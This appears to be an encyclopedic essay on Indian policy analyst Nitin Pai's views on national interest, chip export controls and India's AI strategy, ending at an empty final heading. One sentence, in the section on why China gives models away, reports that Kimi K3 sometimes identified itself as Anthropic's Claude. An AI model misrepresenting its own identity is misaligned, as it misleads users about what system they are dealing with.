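# Nitin Pai on AI strategy, technology geopolitics and India's national interest

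## Nitin Pai's career and idea of the national interest

Nitin Pai is an Indian policy analyst, columnist and teacher. They co-founded and direct the Takshashila Institution, a think tank and school of public policy in Bengaluru, and write "The Intersection", a fortnightly column in the newspaper Mint. Much of Pai's work concerns how technology, now including semiconductors and artificial intelligence (AI), shifts power between countries and what India should do about it. Pai judges policy in all these fields by India's national interest, meaning roughly the well-being of the people who live there, and used that test long before writing about AI.

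### From telecoms to geopolitics

Pai trained as an engineer before turning to foreign policy. Pai's self-mocking biography, *Where I overstate my case, exaggerate my achievements*, describes an electrical engineering degree at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, followed by many years working on technology policy for the Singapore government, including "a small role" in deregulating telecommunications. Between two spells in government, Pai sold satellite and undersea cable capacity for the telecoms company SingTel, which built a cable from Singapore to Chennai during that period. Pai later earned a master's in public administration from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, and moved back to India in 2012. The official biography, Takshashila Institution's *Nitin Pai*, puts the government service at more than a decade. It still lists Pai as a member of the state of Karnataka's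 Vision Group on Higher Education, a role Pai dates to 2019–2022.

Pai began writing in Singapore, starting a policy blog, The Acorn, in 2003 and a monthly magazine, Pragati: The Indian National Interest Review, in April 2007. Pai later wrote columns for Yahoo India, Business Standard, ThePrint and Mint. Takshashila grew out of the group around the magazine. It existed by 25 May 2010, when the byline on Pai's *Pax Indica* column for Yahoo named Pai as its founder, two years before Pai moved home.

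In those years Pai wrote mostly about China, Pakistan and the Indian Ocean. Pai returned to technology later, as they came to think that networks and information were changing politics. Pai now speaks about technology regularly, for instance on the Australia India Institute's *Chats Over Chai*, where they discussed US-China competition and open-source technology.

### How Takshashila works, and whom it influences

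Takshashila does research and teaches, and most of its AI work comes from its *High-Tech Geopolitics Programme*, which, according to its page, studies technology "from an Indian national interest perspective". The programme covers AI, semiconductors, critical minerals, open technology and advanced computing. It publishes long discussion papers, short blog posts and newspaper articles, and runs a 12-week course on technology and policy for engineers, lawyers and officials. The institution also has a fellowship scheme and a daily podcast. Pai is one of fourteen people on the programme's team list, but Pranay Kotasthane, the deputy director, chairs it. A Takshashila paper on AI is therefore evidence of Pai's view only if he signed it.

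The one public statement about Takshashila's funding comes from a friend, Amit Varma, who used to edit Pragati and records his podcast, The Seen and the Unseen, in Takshashila's studio. Introducing *Ep 318*, a long interview from 2023, he said that Takshashila accepts no foreign funding, supports no party and has kept to both rules "at a high cost". He did not say who funds it. Because Takshashila writes about chip subsidies and data-centre policy, it would be more useful to know the names of its Indian donors than to know that it has no foreign ones.

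Pai's influence on government is harder to establish than his output. His one listed government appointment was to the Karnataka group, which dealt with universities. Anantha Nageswaran, a co-founder of Takshashila, later became chief economic adviser to the Indian government. Pai was also one of the eight people who wrote the strategy report *India's Path to Power* (Aiyar, Khilnani and colleagues), which they worked on from May 2020 to September 2021. Two of the others, Shivshankar Menon and Shyam Saran, are former foreign secretaries. These are good connections, but they don't show that the government adopted his proposals.

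Two technology proposals could in principle show more influence on policy, but neither Takshashila's programme page nor Pai's biography lists a law, rule or official report that took up either one. The first is Takshashila's policy advisory on a working paper about generative AI and copyright, and the second is Pai's call for a Cabinet Committee on Science and Technology, made in a January 2025 column. The remaining evidence concerns teaching. Varma put the number of former students at over 10,000, with another thousand each year, and according to an older Takshashila biography, Pai has taught officers at India's Army War College and College of Defence Management. Some of those people probably do carry the ideas into ministries and headquarters, but student numbers can't confirm this.

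### From well-being to power

The clearest definition of the national interest from Pai's circle is "the well-being and development of all its citizens". Wikipedia's entry on the magazine *Pragati* quotes it from writers at the magazine and its parent website, without crediting Pai by name. The writers argue that people need a state to enjoy their rights in practice, since without one the strong prey on the weak, and that people give up some freedom in return for this protection. In their view, the state therefore exists for its citizens' sake, and its survival and security matter because citizens' freedom depends on them. They conclude that India should maximise its power relative to other states.

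The magazine's first editorial, which was unsigned, is based on the same idea. The economist Atanu Dey (2007) reproduced it in full in a post titled *Pragati*. Its writers said the national interest lay in defeating "divide and rule" at home by upholding individual rights and removing barriers to equal opportunity. They also listed among their themes realism in international relations, the view that states act mainly on power and interest because no authority above them enforces rules.

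Pai calls the goal *yogakshema*, a Sanskrit term from Indian philosophy. In the Mercatus Center interview *Nitin Pai on Educating Citizens*, they translated it as "happiness, well-being and prosperity" and explained it as the ability to enjoy what one has worked for. The term is also central to the Takshashila Institution's *A National Security Doctrine for India* (2019), which the institution's Geostrategy Programme wrote and which does not carry Pai's name. The doctrine's motto, that strength is power and well-being is the goal, comes from the Arthashastra, Kautilya's ancient treatise on statecraft. The programme's staff read Kautilya as putting the peaceful enjoyment of prosperity ahead of territory or ethnic identity, which is a generous reading because the Arthashastra is a manual for kings. Pai told the Mercatus Center that Kautilya was "more Machiavelli than Machiavelli", and wrote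 a book of fables, The Nitopadesha, partly because the Indian classics instruct rulers and leave out citizens.

The 2019 doctrine uses another Sanskrit term, *matsya-nyaya*, to explain why a state that exists for its citizens' well-being should seek power. The term means the law of the fishes, under which the big eat the small. A constitution and courts end this condition inside a country, but there is no sovereign to end it between countries, so a state that cannot deter or coerce others cannot protect its people's interests abroad.

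In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Pai argued on *Ep 268* of The Seen and the Unseen that order among states depends above all on how power is distributed. Order holds when one dominant state imposes rules that suit it, or when several states are strong enough to check one another. Pai thought the relative calm from 1989 to about 2010 had ended because neither condition clearly held any longer, and that in such a period powerful countries "can do whatever they want and get away with it". Pai applied the same reasoning to values, arguing that liberal democracy was not predestined to win and that people who want their idea of right and wrong to prevail in the world need the power to establish it.

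Pai's *Foreign policy: Not by Ahimsa alone* (*ahimsa* means non-violence), written after conversations with senior Indian diplomats, complained that India's foreign-policy establishment had come to find the use of force abroad inconceivable. It urged New Delhi to treat military capacity as insurance against the failure of diplomacy.

The same premise appears in softer words in Pai's work on AI. In *A Pathway to AI Governance*, Reddy, Pai and colleagues (2024) wrote that international relations "often operates on the principle of amoral realism", and concluded that India must not let military uses of AI tilt the balance of power too far towards an adversary. The paper has five authors, so the wording is not Pai's alone. The word "often" also leaves room for rules and cooperation, which the law of the fishes does not.

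In Pai's argument, economic growth is the most direct way to make people better off. Varma credited him with a rule of thumb that each 1% rise in GDP lifts 2% to 3% of the population out of poverty. That cannot be right as stated, because at 6% growth India would have had no poor people left within a few years. The figure is plausible if it means 2% to 3% of the poor.

Economic growth also funds national power. Pai made this point about the United States in the 2010 Yahoo column, which described an Obama administration constrained by a weak economy and by "a mountain of debt that it owes to its geopolitical rival". The 2019 doctrine describes a less direct, political route, in which a state that gives everyone *yogakshema* gains social cohesion, cohesion produces political will, and political will produces power. It concludes that at India's present stage national security should mainly serve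 economic development.

Power thus protects well-being, which in turn increases power. The two may grow together over decades, but they compete in any single budget, and the texts do not specify how much of one India should give up for the other. Pai's emphasis has varied, with a call for sharply higher military strength and a possible "immediate surge" in defence spending in October 2024, and one for investment in social capital and productivity two months later.

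Well-being and relative power can also conflict over trade. If India's aim is its people's well-being, it should accept a deal that makes it richer even if the deal makes China richer still, but if its aim is to maximise relative power, it should perhaps refuse. The 2019 doctrine favours openness and warns India against cutting itself off from the world economy. This suggests that well-being ranks first when the two conflict, as the definition requires.

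### Between Washington and Beijing

Pai's views on how India should deal with the United States and China have changed less in aim, and more in confidence, than any other part of his thought. The 2010 column began with India's rivalry with China. Pai argued that nuclear weapons made a major war unattractive to both sides, so the contest had moved to the Indian Ocean, cyberspace, and resources and markets. He concluded that India was therefore better off if the United States remained the world's predominant power.

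Yet they did not recommend an alliance. The United States was still the main benefactor of Pakistan, which had long waged a proxy war against India, and domestic politics in both democracies kept leading to decisions that ignored their common interests. India should therefore "swing". Borrowing from Henry Kissinger, Pai proposed that India keep closer relations with both the United States and China than they have with each other, so that it always has more options than either.

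Swinging in this sense is different from staying neutral. Pai thought India would get credit for swinging only once it had shown that it could hurt one side and please the other. India's environment minister, for example, had boasted of saving China from isolation at the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit. Pai complained that India "swung too early" and should have waited until China was properly isolated and the favour was worth more.

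By 2019, Takshashila's doctrine already described India as a swing power that had played this role since independence "and well before". Pai (2025) later took a different view in *India Isn't a Global Swing Power but Should Aim to Become One*, citing two failures from the preceding six months. India could not deter China from actively helping Pakistan during a military conflict, and it lacked the weight to stop the United States from singling it out for tariffs. Pai proposed that the future test should be whether both China and the United States need India's support to pursue their own interests. The goal is unchanged since 2010, but Pai now concedes that India lacks the means to achieve it.

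The strategy also treats Washington and Beijing differently. Pai (2024), in the Mint column *Taking a step back to understand why national security types are concerning…*, observed that no country has built a chip industry while at odds with the United States. A country that needs one power's technology and fears the other's army has less freedom to move between them than the Kissinger formula implies. The formula also works only while the United States and China are on bad terms, which India does not control. In 2010 Pai dismissed the idea of the two jointly managing world affairs as a fantasy. If they did strike bargains over Asia, India's leverage would shrink however skilfully it acted.

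The main rival view is that India should pick a side, at least in part. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2012) held that neither India's example as a democracy nor its own military build-up was likely to make it secure, and that it needed "preferential strategic partnerships" in trade, defence and diplomacy, above all with the United States. Pai thinks India has leverage when both sides want it as a partner and it has committed to neither, while on the Carnegie view an uncommitted country gets little help when it needs it.

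The events of 2025 partly support each view. China's aid to Pakistan is what one would expect if India was too weak to stand by itself, which supports the case for partners. The tariffs weaken that case, because Washington also raised them on treaty allies such as Japan and South Korea, so a closer partnership might not have spared India. On balance, the year's events weakened the claim that India was already a swing power more than they weakened the advice that it should become one.

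### Can the national interest justify anything?

Critics of realism have long complained that "national interest" is an empty phrase that any government can define as it likes. In *Why Morals Matter in Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (2020) dismissed the claim that every state pursues its national interest as "tautological or at best trivial", and argued that what matters is how leaders choose to define that interest. Pai said in a talk at the Army War College that "India must project power abroad to stay united at home", and a critic writing for the website India Together asked what that would mean for the security of the region. If unity at home is a reason for projecting power abroad, it is hard to think of a deployment it could not justify.

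Pai is not known to have replied to Nye's argument, but Pai's writing could support a reply, starting with its definition of the national interest as the well-being of all citizens. Under that definition, a policy that serves the ruling party, or one community at the expense of another, is not in the national interest, whatever the government calls it.

The constitution adds a further limit. In a column for ThePrint, *One thing India can teach the West is this*, Pai defended a "civic nationalism" built on the justice, liberty, equality and fraternity promised in the constitution's preamble, and warned that a nationalism that insists on one language and one religion could tear India apart. Pai made the same case for liberal nationalism in Newslaundry's *NL Conversation* (2020). Pai also holds that citizens have a duty to enforce the limits, and told the Mercatus Center that people are obliged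 to criticise even a leader they love and voted for, because a leader who hears no criticism goes wrong.

This test works fairly well against abuses at home. A critic can use it to argue that a government has misjudged the national interest, as Pai did in the 2010 column, which faulted a sitting prime minister and one of his ministers for letting personal loyalties to Washington or Beijing take the place of strategy. The test is much weaker on conduct abroad. It counts only the well-being of Indian citizens, and on The Seen and the Unseen Pai called any particular value system "arbitrary". A policy that enriched Indians by impoverishing Bangladeshis would pass the test as written. Prudence might still rule it out, but only because angry neighbours could harm India.

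Even in domestic policy, Pai's definition does not settle how to weigh income against security, or growth now against safety later. Two honest people could apply it to the same chip subsidy and disagree, and they would have to argue from evidence about the subsidy's costs and effects.

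## Semiconductors and the rivalry between the United States and China

Pai wrote about the chip war in a Mint column of 11 March 2024, and a pre-publication draft is on Pai's website. By then the United States had spent almost two years tightening export controls against China's chip industry. These controls are government limits on selling specified technology to specified foreign buyers. Pai explained why Washington accepted the cost to its own companies, forecast the results and offered India some advice. Pai's colleague Pranay Kotasthane, who has done most of Takshashila's detailed chip research, thinks the controls have achieved less than Pai expected.

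### Why governments fight over chips

Pai wrote that power once came from land, sea routes, factories and nuclear weapons, and that in the Information Age it comes from data, algorithms and intellectual property. Chips give these abstract sources of power a physical form that a government can withhold, and nearly every computer, network, vehicle and weapon needs chips.

Pai called chips "zero-sum goods in a massively non-zero sum economy", meaning that one country's gain in chips is another's loss, whereas most trade benefits both sides. That is roughly right in the short run, because a chip in an American data centre can't also run in a Chinese one, and the few factories that make the best chips can't expand quickly. Over several years those factories can expand, and sales to China help pay for the seller's next round of research. The lead itself is still zero-sum, since two rivals can't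 both be ahead. Pai qualified his claim by adding that chips are the source of power "at least in the eyes of world leaders".

Pai concluded that Washington's official reason for the controls was real but incomplete. The US national security advisor had justified them by citing weapons of mass destruction, hypersonic missiles and mass surveillance. Pai thought that withholding the most advanced chips also contained an economic competitor, because those chips let the United States dominate the world economy.

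The early controls fit this reading better than the later ones. Kotasthane's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (Takshashila Institution, 2026) traces their history. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of Nvidia's leading graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. A year later it widened the rules to cover versions that Nvidia had redesigned to stay under the limits. The Trump administration banned an even weaker chip, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In January 2026 it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200, with a 25% surcharge for the US government, a decision that is hard to reconcile with containment.

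Ten months later, the United States tightened its policy again. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires a licence for chips in any data centre worldwide that rents significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because US officials fear buyers could divert them from there. Besides containment, Washington has wanted revenue and a trade deal, which Pai's account leaves out.

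### What a nanometre label means

Pai's forecasts use the industry's "nanometre" labels, which refer to a manufacturing generation and no longer measure any part of the chip. A smaller number usually means more transistors, the switches that do the computing, in the same area. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, which China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, makes on its third-generation "7nm" process. The chip's tightest metal lines repeat every 32.5 nanometres and its transistor gates every 57. Intel's newest process, 18A, is labelled as equivalent to 1.8 nanometres, but its tightest metal lines repeat every 36 nanometres.

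Transistor density is a better guide. According to Tom's Hardware, the teardown's figures are 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for SMIC's process and 107.7 million for N6, an older process from TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker.

The main obstacle to making chip features smaller is lithography, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) explains that deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and that the better ones shine it through a film of water to sharpen the pattern. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and print finer patterns in fewer steps. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC relies on DUV instead and prints its finest layers in several passes, each of which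 adds cost and another chance of a defect.

### How the forecasts have held up

Pai expected Chinese industry to manage 14nm chips "at best" in 2024, with the United States at 2nm, about four generations ahead. Taken literally, the forecast for China was wrong when Pai made it, because SMIC had been shipping 7nm chips since about 2022. Pai mentioned Huawei's 7nm chips in the same sentence, but said their makers had used Western equipment bought before the sanctions, so Pai probably meant what China could do without that equipment. In that case, even 14nm may have been too optimistic, because Lee reported that Chinese-built immersion DUV machines were entering mass production only in 2026. But SMIC kept using the machines it already owned and improved its 7nm process twice with them. The American figure was also too optimistic, since Apple and Qualcomm were still using TSMC's 3nm- and 4nm-class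 processes in mid-2026.

Pai also wrote that Washington had set China back by at least five years and potentially more than ten. This is harder to check because it depends on where China would be now without the controls. China's distance from the leading chipmakers is easier to measure. In 2020, before US rules cut it off, Huawei was among the first customers for TSMC's 5nm process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reported that SMIC's best process was still well short of the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Huawei's best Chinese-made phone chip was therefore made on a less advanced process than the one TSMC had used for it in 2020.

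That fits the lower end of Pai's range, though the evidence on performance is mixed. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin 9030 Pro was about level with three-year-old Android flagships but far behind on efficiency. Apple's low-power core was 20% faster than Huawei's fastest core and drew 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's.

SMIC was behind TSMC before the controls began, so the controls can't account for the whole gap. Kotasthane estimates that they gave the United States perhaps two to three years at the leading edge. Pai did not explain the basis for the figure of five to ten years. The upper figure looks most plausible for EUV, which TSMC was already using to make Huawei's chips by 2020 and which no Chinese company had in production in September 2026.

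Of the three forecasts, Pai's prediction that the industry would split into two competing ecosystems by 2034 is holding up best so far. SMIC made 90.8% of its third-quarter revenue in China, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), a report of company results in the state-run Global Times. Beijing is also encouraging the split. In August 2025 it told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying the H20 chip, just after Washington had allowed its sale again. Huawei has brought forward its next AI processor by three quarters, to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026).

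Pai expected the two systems to overlap in the middle and lower parts of the industry and diverge at the cutting edge. Huawei's newest phones show some of that overlap, since some units use memory from Samsung and others use memory from the Chinese company CXMT. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) found that Chinese factories were running at full capacity and raising prices on older kinds of chips, but that China still lagged in lithography, high-end measuring equipment and the most advanced chips. Pai added that suppliers could serve both sides only if their governments permitted it. The November rule makes that condition harder to meet for companies in Singapore or Malaysia, because Washington now has a say as well.

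### Whether denial works

Two Takshashila papers from 2026, neither by Pai, examine whether technology denial achieves its purpose. Goswami (2026), in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, compared cases from nuclear, space, computing and other fields. He argued that denial works best when a few cooperating countries control the supply chain and the target has neither strong research of its own nor other partners. Iraq had neither in the 1980s and failed to get nuclear technology, while India had strong research and mastered the whole nuclear fuel cycle despite decades of restrictions.

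Goswami puts China among the hardest targets. He expects the chip controls to bring large tactical gains for three to five years, China to reach rough parity in about a decade, and the world market to stay divided. The framework is useful, but the dates rest on an analogy with India's pursuit of nuclear technology, which changed slowly, whereas the chipmakers China is chasing bring out a new process every few years. Goswami argues instead that fast change makes controls obsolete sooner. This may be true of software, but it has not yet been true of EUV machines.

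In his brief, Kotasthane writes that export controls on AI chips rest on the assumptions that without advanced chips China will lack compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI), and that without compute it will lack capable AI. He thinks the second assumption no longer holds, because Chinese firms have made up for weaker chips with cheap energy, better algorithms and many engineers. His main evidence is the success of DeepSeek and other Chinese labs. He would keep limits on the best lithography machines but sees no sense in restricting chips. He argues that American sales would also keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software and help fund Nvidia's research, while a ban speeds up China's search for substitutes.

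Pai concludes that India should be wary of endorsing the American strategy, because its success would leave India with a single supplier. His emphasis was different in 2023, when he said in Brookings' *India's technology competition with China* that India wanted the United States to win the technology contest, though he also favoured working with Chinese companies on non-strategic chips.

The case against selling the chips to China is stronger than the brief allows. Kotasthane accepts that some Chinese AI firms are probably short of compute, which suggests that chip controls still slow them down. He weighs the danger of Chinese hardware and models inside India, but not how better American chips might help the Chinese army on India's border. The omission matters because the 2024 governance paper that Pai co-wrote raises concerns about adversaries' military AI. No known text by Pai discusses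 whether Washington should sell these chips.

### What India should do

Pai's advice to India takes up one paragraph of the column. He supported public money for basic chipmaking because no country had built the industry without massive state help. He thought India's good relations with Washington left it well placed, but told New Delhi to work out how to make better use of East Asian supply chains. He quoted Kotasthane's book on chip geopolitics, which forecasts that dependence on East Asia will last another two decades whatever governments spend.

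The Indian government launched the India Semiconductor Mission in 2021. In *Geopolitical Limits of India’s Semiconductor Ambitions* (The India Forum, 2024), the historian Sandeep Bhardwaj put its budget at nearly US$10 billion, with subsidies of up to half a project's capital cost. In April 2026 Kotasthane counted eight assembly-and-test plants and one commercial fabrication plant under construction. The Carnegie Endowment noted in May 2026 that India was aiming mainly at older kinds of chip for cars, aerospace and consumer electronics, which is close to what Pai recommended.

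Kotasthane would put more emphasis on chip design. India already designs about 20% of the world's chips, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Pranay Kotasthane quoted in The Wall Street Journal on India’s semiconductor push*, but mostly for foreign companies that own the results. The government estimated the combined yearly revenue of Indian chip-design companies at under 1.5 billion rupees, or roughly US$20 million. On manufacturing, Kotasthane told Scroll in 2021 that India should start with something like a specialised 65nm plant before spending heavily on newer processes.

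He also wanted India to work through the Quad, its grouping with the United States, Japan and Australia. In *Siliconpolitik*, Kotasthane (2021) based the case for this on the members' different strengths. The United States leads in design and Japan in chipmaking materials, while Australia has lithium and other minerals and India has engineers. Companies could combine these strengths only if governments relaxed their limits on technology transfer and investment. In February 2026 India joined a different grouping, the US-led Pax Silica, to secure chips, design software and equipment. Kotasthane warns that membership does not guarantee any particular quantity or price.

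Other Indian writers want more self-reliance. Matthan (2025), in *US tech curbs and China's AI success hold lessons for us*, argued that denying a country technology often spurs it to build its own, and that India must also build its own. Arun fears that relying on Intel could stifle Indian research just when China has shown what domestic research can achieve. Their worry about dependence is sound. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council told the Brookings podcast that India bought US$4.25 billion of its US$5.38 billion of chip imports from China in 2021, and Pai's column does not discuss that reliance.

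China is a discouraging model for full self-reliance. By Bhardwaj's count it had invested close to US$100 billion since 2014, ten times India's fund, and it still can't make EUV machines. Kotasthane objects that a country that makes all its own chips must pay for a new generation of factories every three or four years. India can reduce its reliance on China more cheaply by making some older chips at home and buying the rest from several friendly countries.

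Even that limited plan could waste money. Indian governments tried to start a chip industry in 1983, 2007 and 2012, and Bhardwaj records that each attempt failed. Vietnam, Indonesia and the Philippines are now bidding for the same plants, so chipmakers can use one government's subsidy offer to seek a larger one from another. Pai is right that every successful country spent heavily, but some countries that spent heavily failed. Pai judges policy by the well-being of Indians, which means the money has to do more good in chips than it would elsewhere, and Pai offered no estimate of that. The commercial fab was still under construction in April 2026, so it is too early to know whether Indian plants can survive without support. Rising prices for older Chinese chips should help them.

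Bhardwaj's more serious objection concerns strategic autonomy, a state's ability to make its own decisions without being coerced through its dependence on others. The United States gave its greatest help in chips to allies such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. India is unlikely to become a treaty ally, and it could face pressure to enforce American controls against its friends Russia and Iran as it moves towards advanced chips. Even allies have had little protection from American pressure. In 1986 the United States made Japan restrain its chip exports and open its market.

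Recent American rules support his argument. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed limits that would have held India to the equivalent of 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips over three years, and the Trump administration dropped them four months later. The November 2026 rule adds Thailand, an American treaty ally, to its list, but not India. Pai is right that India can't build this industry against American opposition, but good relations with Washington won't guarantee supply. That makes his advice about East Asia more important than its single sentence suggests. Bhardwaj reaches the same conclusion and points out that India stayed out of the region's main trade agreement in 2019 and later opposed bringing South-East Asian countries into a supply-chain initiative with Japan and Australia.

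## What AI strategy India should follow

Pai and several co-authors advise India to focus on using AI and to build only selected parts of it at home. This strategy works only if other countries keep making good models available, and in 2026 both the United States and China moved to restrict access to theirs. The opposing view is that India must build its own frontier models, the most capable kind.

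### An industrial plan

Pai wrote *A Pathway to AI Governance* with four Takshashila colleagues, Bharath Reddy, Rijesh Panicker, Satya Sahu and Sridhar Krishna. They published it in November 2023 and revised it in June 2024. They were mainly concerned with AI as an industry and how India could keep it open to competition.

Reddy and colleagues divide the AI supply chain into four stages: data, compute, models and applications. Data and compute go into making a model, and applications run on it. They describe three market structures that differ in how many stages one company controls. Google is fully integrated because it designs chips, holds huge stores of private data, runs a cloud and puts its own models into its products. Microsoft and OpenAI were partially integrated because OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's cloud, which was the only big cloud to offer them. In the disaggregated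 structure, which academics and open-source developers tend to prefer, unconnected suppliers provide the data, compute and model.

Indian firms work mostly on AI applications and rent computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also sell them. An Indian start-up may therefore compete with its own cloud provider, and the fees for moving data out make it expensive to leave. Reddy and colleagues favour light regulation, including an industry-led body to write codes of conduct, and want India to use the size of its market to bargain for better terms. The dominant cloud companies could easily gain control of that body too.

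On data, they argue that people own what they generate online and that companies should need explicit permission to use it. They base this on India's Account Aggregator system, through which a customer can, for example, let a bank share financial records with a lender. In the first version, Reddy and colleagues suggested that a similar system would let people keep their data out of AI training. By 2024 they had conceded that the design suits inference (running a finished model) but not training. The concession is large because much of the advantage they attribute to Google lies in training data. Their proposals for public data look easier to carry out. The government could open the archives of its broadcasters, Doordarshan and All India Radio, which are rich in Indian languages, and set up a body of data scientists to make official datasets consistent.

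They want some sovereign compute for military and government work, shared with industry and universities, but warn that chips bought in bulk would age quickly and leave India dependent on Nvidia. Nvidia had 91.4% of the market for business GPUs, and its licence forbids the translation software that would let programs written for its chips run on a rival's. Reddy and colleagues describe a "compute conundrum" in which a country can either build as much capacity as possible in pursuit of artificial general intelligence or build less for particular uses such as farming and health. For now, they choose to build less. They also point out that nobody had a reliable measure of how much compute India already had or would need.

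Reddy and colleagues also infer from figures on talent and research spending that India's advantage lies in engineering and applications. India produced nearly twice as many master's-level engineers as the United States but less than a third as many PhDs, and over 80% of its top AI researchers left the country. It spent 0.64% of GDP on research and development, compared with China's 2.4%. Reddy and colleagues still want more research money and new centres of excellence. The same figures could support the opposite strategy. If researchers leave because there is no frontier laboratory to work in, a country that specialises in applications will keep losing them.

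At the model stage, they propose regular grants to existing open-source AI projects, Indian or foreign, so that India does not pay to repeat other people's work. They make an exception for technology with military uses, where they think India needs assured access.

Reddy and colleagues also expect AI to help an overstretched state do more. In 2023 they had compared the possible gains with those from UPI, India's instant payment system. They draw on the economists Vijay Kelkar and Ajay Shah, who argue that a state's hardest jobs, such as collecting tax, combine many transactions with official discretion, high stakes for the individual and some secrecy. AI could process more transactions and leave officials less discretion. But it would not lower the stakes, and a tax model that nobody could inspect would add to the secrecy.

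### What DeepSeek changed

In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model close to the best American ones. R1 is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. A strictly open-source model would also include its training code and data. Pai argued in Mint on 10 February 2025 that DeepSeek had moved value from building models to using them. He added that policy can shape diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across firms, government and households.

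The first half of the argument has held up well on price. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, showing that Chinese open models' share on the service rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later. The paper also cites a July 2026 Nikkei Asia report that Indian companies were switching to Chinese models, with one investor saying that start-ups were cutting costs by "an order of magnitude".

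Who gets the value is less certain. According to a Mozilla report that Kotasthane and colleagues quote, profit is moving to the software that controls what a model can see, remember and do. OpenAI and Anthropic now build that software themselves. In *Can India shake off the label of being ‘shorted by AI’?*, a column in China's state-run Global Times, Lan (2026) argues that profits in India's IT industry are shifting from labour towards computing power and products. Indian software exports still grew by 8.2% in 2025–26, to US$221.4 billion. Cheap models have helped Indian users, but they don't guarantee that Indian companies will keep the savings.

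### Why China gives its models away

In a paper published on 7 August 2026, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy ask why Chinese companies give away open-weight AI models despite the expense, and what might make them stop. They estimate that training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 costs around US$200 million, and weigh five motives for giving it away.

The simplest explanation is that Chinese models cost less to make than they appear to. DeepSeek reported that training R1 cost US$294,000, although that excludes the cost of the base model R1 started from. Chinese laboratories save money by activating only part of a model for each query and by building on one another's releases. They also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, sometimes identified itself as Anthropic's Claude, and a White House official accused Moonshot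 of copying American models on a large scale.

Cheap capital is a second motive, or at least an enabling condition, for giving models away. Beijing keeps household savings inside state-dominated banks, which gives it money to lend to favoured industries, and provincial governments pay 20% to 50% of some firms' cloud bills for training. So many companies joined in that the regulator had registered 820 language models by early 2026. In a price war on that scale, a company may have to give its model away to survive.

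Kotasthane and colleagues also see benefits for China in prestige, in damage to American rivals and in sales of infrastructure. DeepSeek's release wiped roughly US$1 trillion off technology stocks. In July 2026 Xi Jinping announced a 29-country World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and promised developing countries 5,000 training places. Free models limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. They also bring customers to Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba, which gives away its Qwen models. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% year on year in the September 2025 quarter. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares giving away models to sell cloud services with Huawei's strategy in telecoms, where buyers came to depend on the equipment around the product. An Indian company can avoid much of that dependence by running the free model on servers it chooses.

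Kotasthane and colleagues conclude that the policy has more than enough reasons behind it and will probably last for a while. But they also quote Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, who said in March 2024 that a company with the leading model would very likely be irrational to release it openly, but that laggards might. If he is right, Chinese openness will fade as Chinese laboratories catch up. Alibaba released its third proprietary model in April 2026, which the Taipei Times (2026) columnist saw as the possible start of a retreat from openness.

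The paper is weakest where it dismisses another explanation, that Chinese companies release their weights because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves. Kotasthane and colleagues answer that Chinese cloud companies have spare capacity, and that Alibaba, which has the most chips, also releases the most models. The point about Alibaba is a good one, but the claim about spare capacity is hard to reconcile with what had just happened at Moonshot. Scientific American reported that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computers, and still planned to publish the weights within days. Kotasthane had also accepted in the chip brief that some Chinese AI firms were probably short of compute. The explanation matters to India because a company that releases weights due to a chip shortage may stop once it has enough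 chips.

Kotasthane and colleagues expect Beijing to restrict exports only after three changes. The industry, which is already consolidating, must shrink to five to eight large companies so that the state can coordinate them. Foreign developers must become tied to Chinese clouds, and other countries' open models must be good enough to keep American prices down without China's help. They expect the first restrictions around late 2028, and only partial ones, with delayed releases, limits on the most capable models, or better terms for friendly countries. Kotasthane gave much the same view on his own two weeks earlier, in an interview he titled *China Touts AI Clout, But Its Openness Won’t Last*.

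They advise India to keep access to several countries' models and avoid tying itself to either the American or the Chinese system. At home, India should follow *atmashakti*, which they define as building strength in a few chosen areas without attempting full self-sufficiency. The areas are applications, data, the design of chips for running AI on local devices, and fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular field. They give no budget or order of priority.

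Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* (October 2026) disputes the idea that India can stay between the American and Chinese systems, arguing that a country which hosts foreign compute, deploys foreign models and sells AI services to foreign companies "cannot be neutral in this geopolitical climate". This is a fair point about data centres, where American companies are the main customers and can ask for something in return. It applies less to open-weight models, since a bank can switch from a Chinese model to an American one on the same machines.

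### The case for building at home

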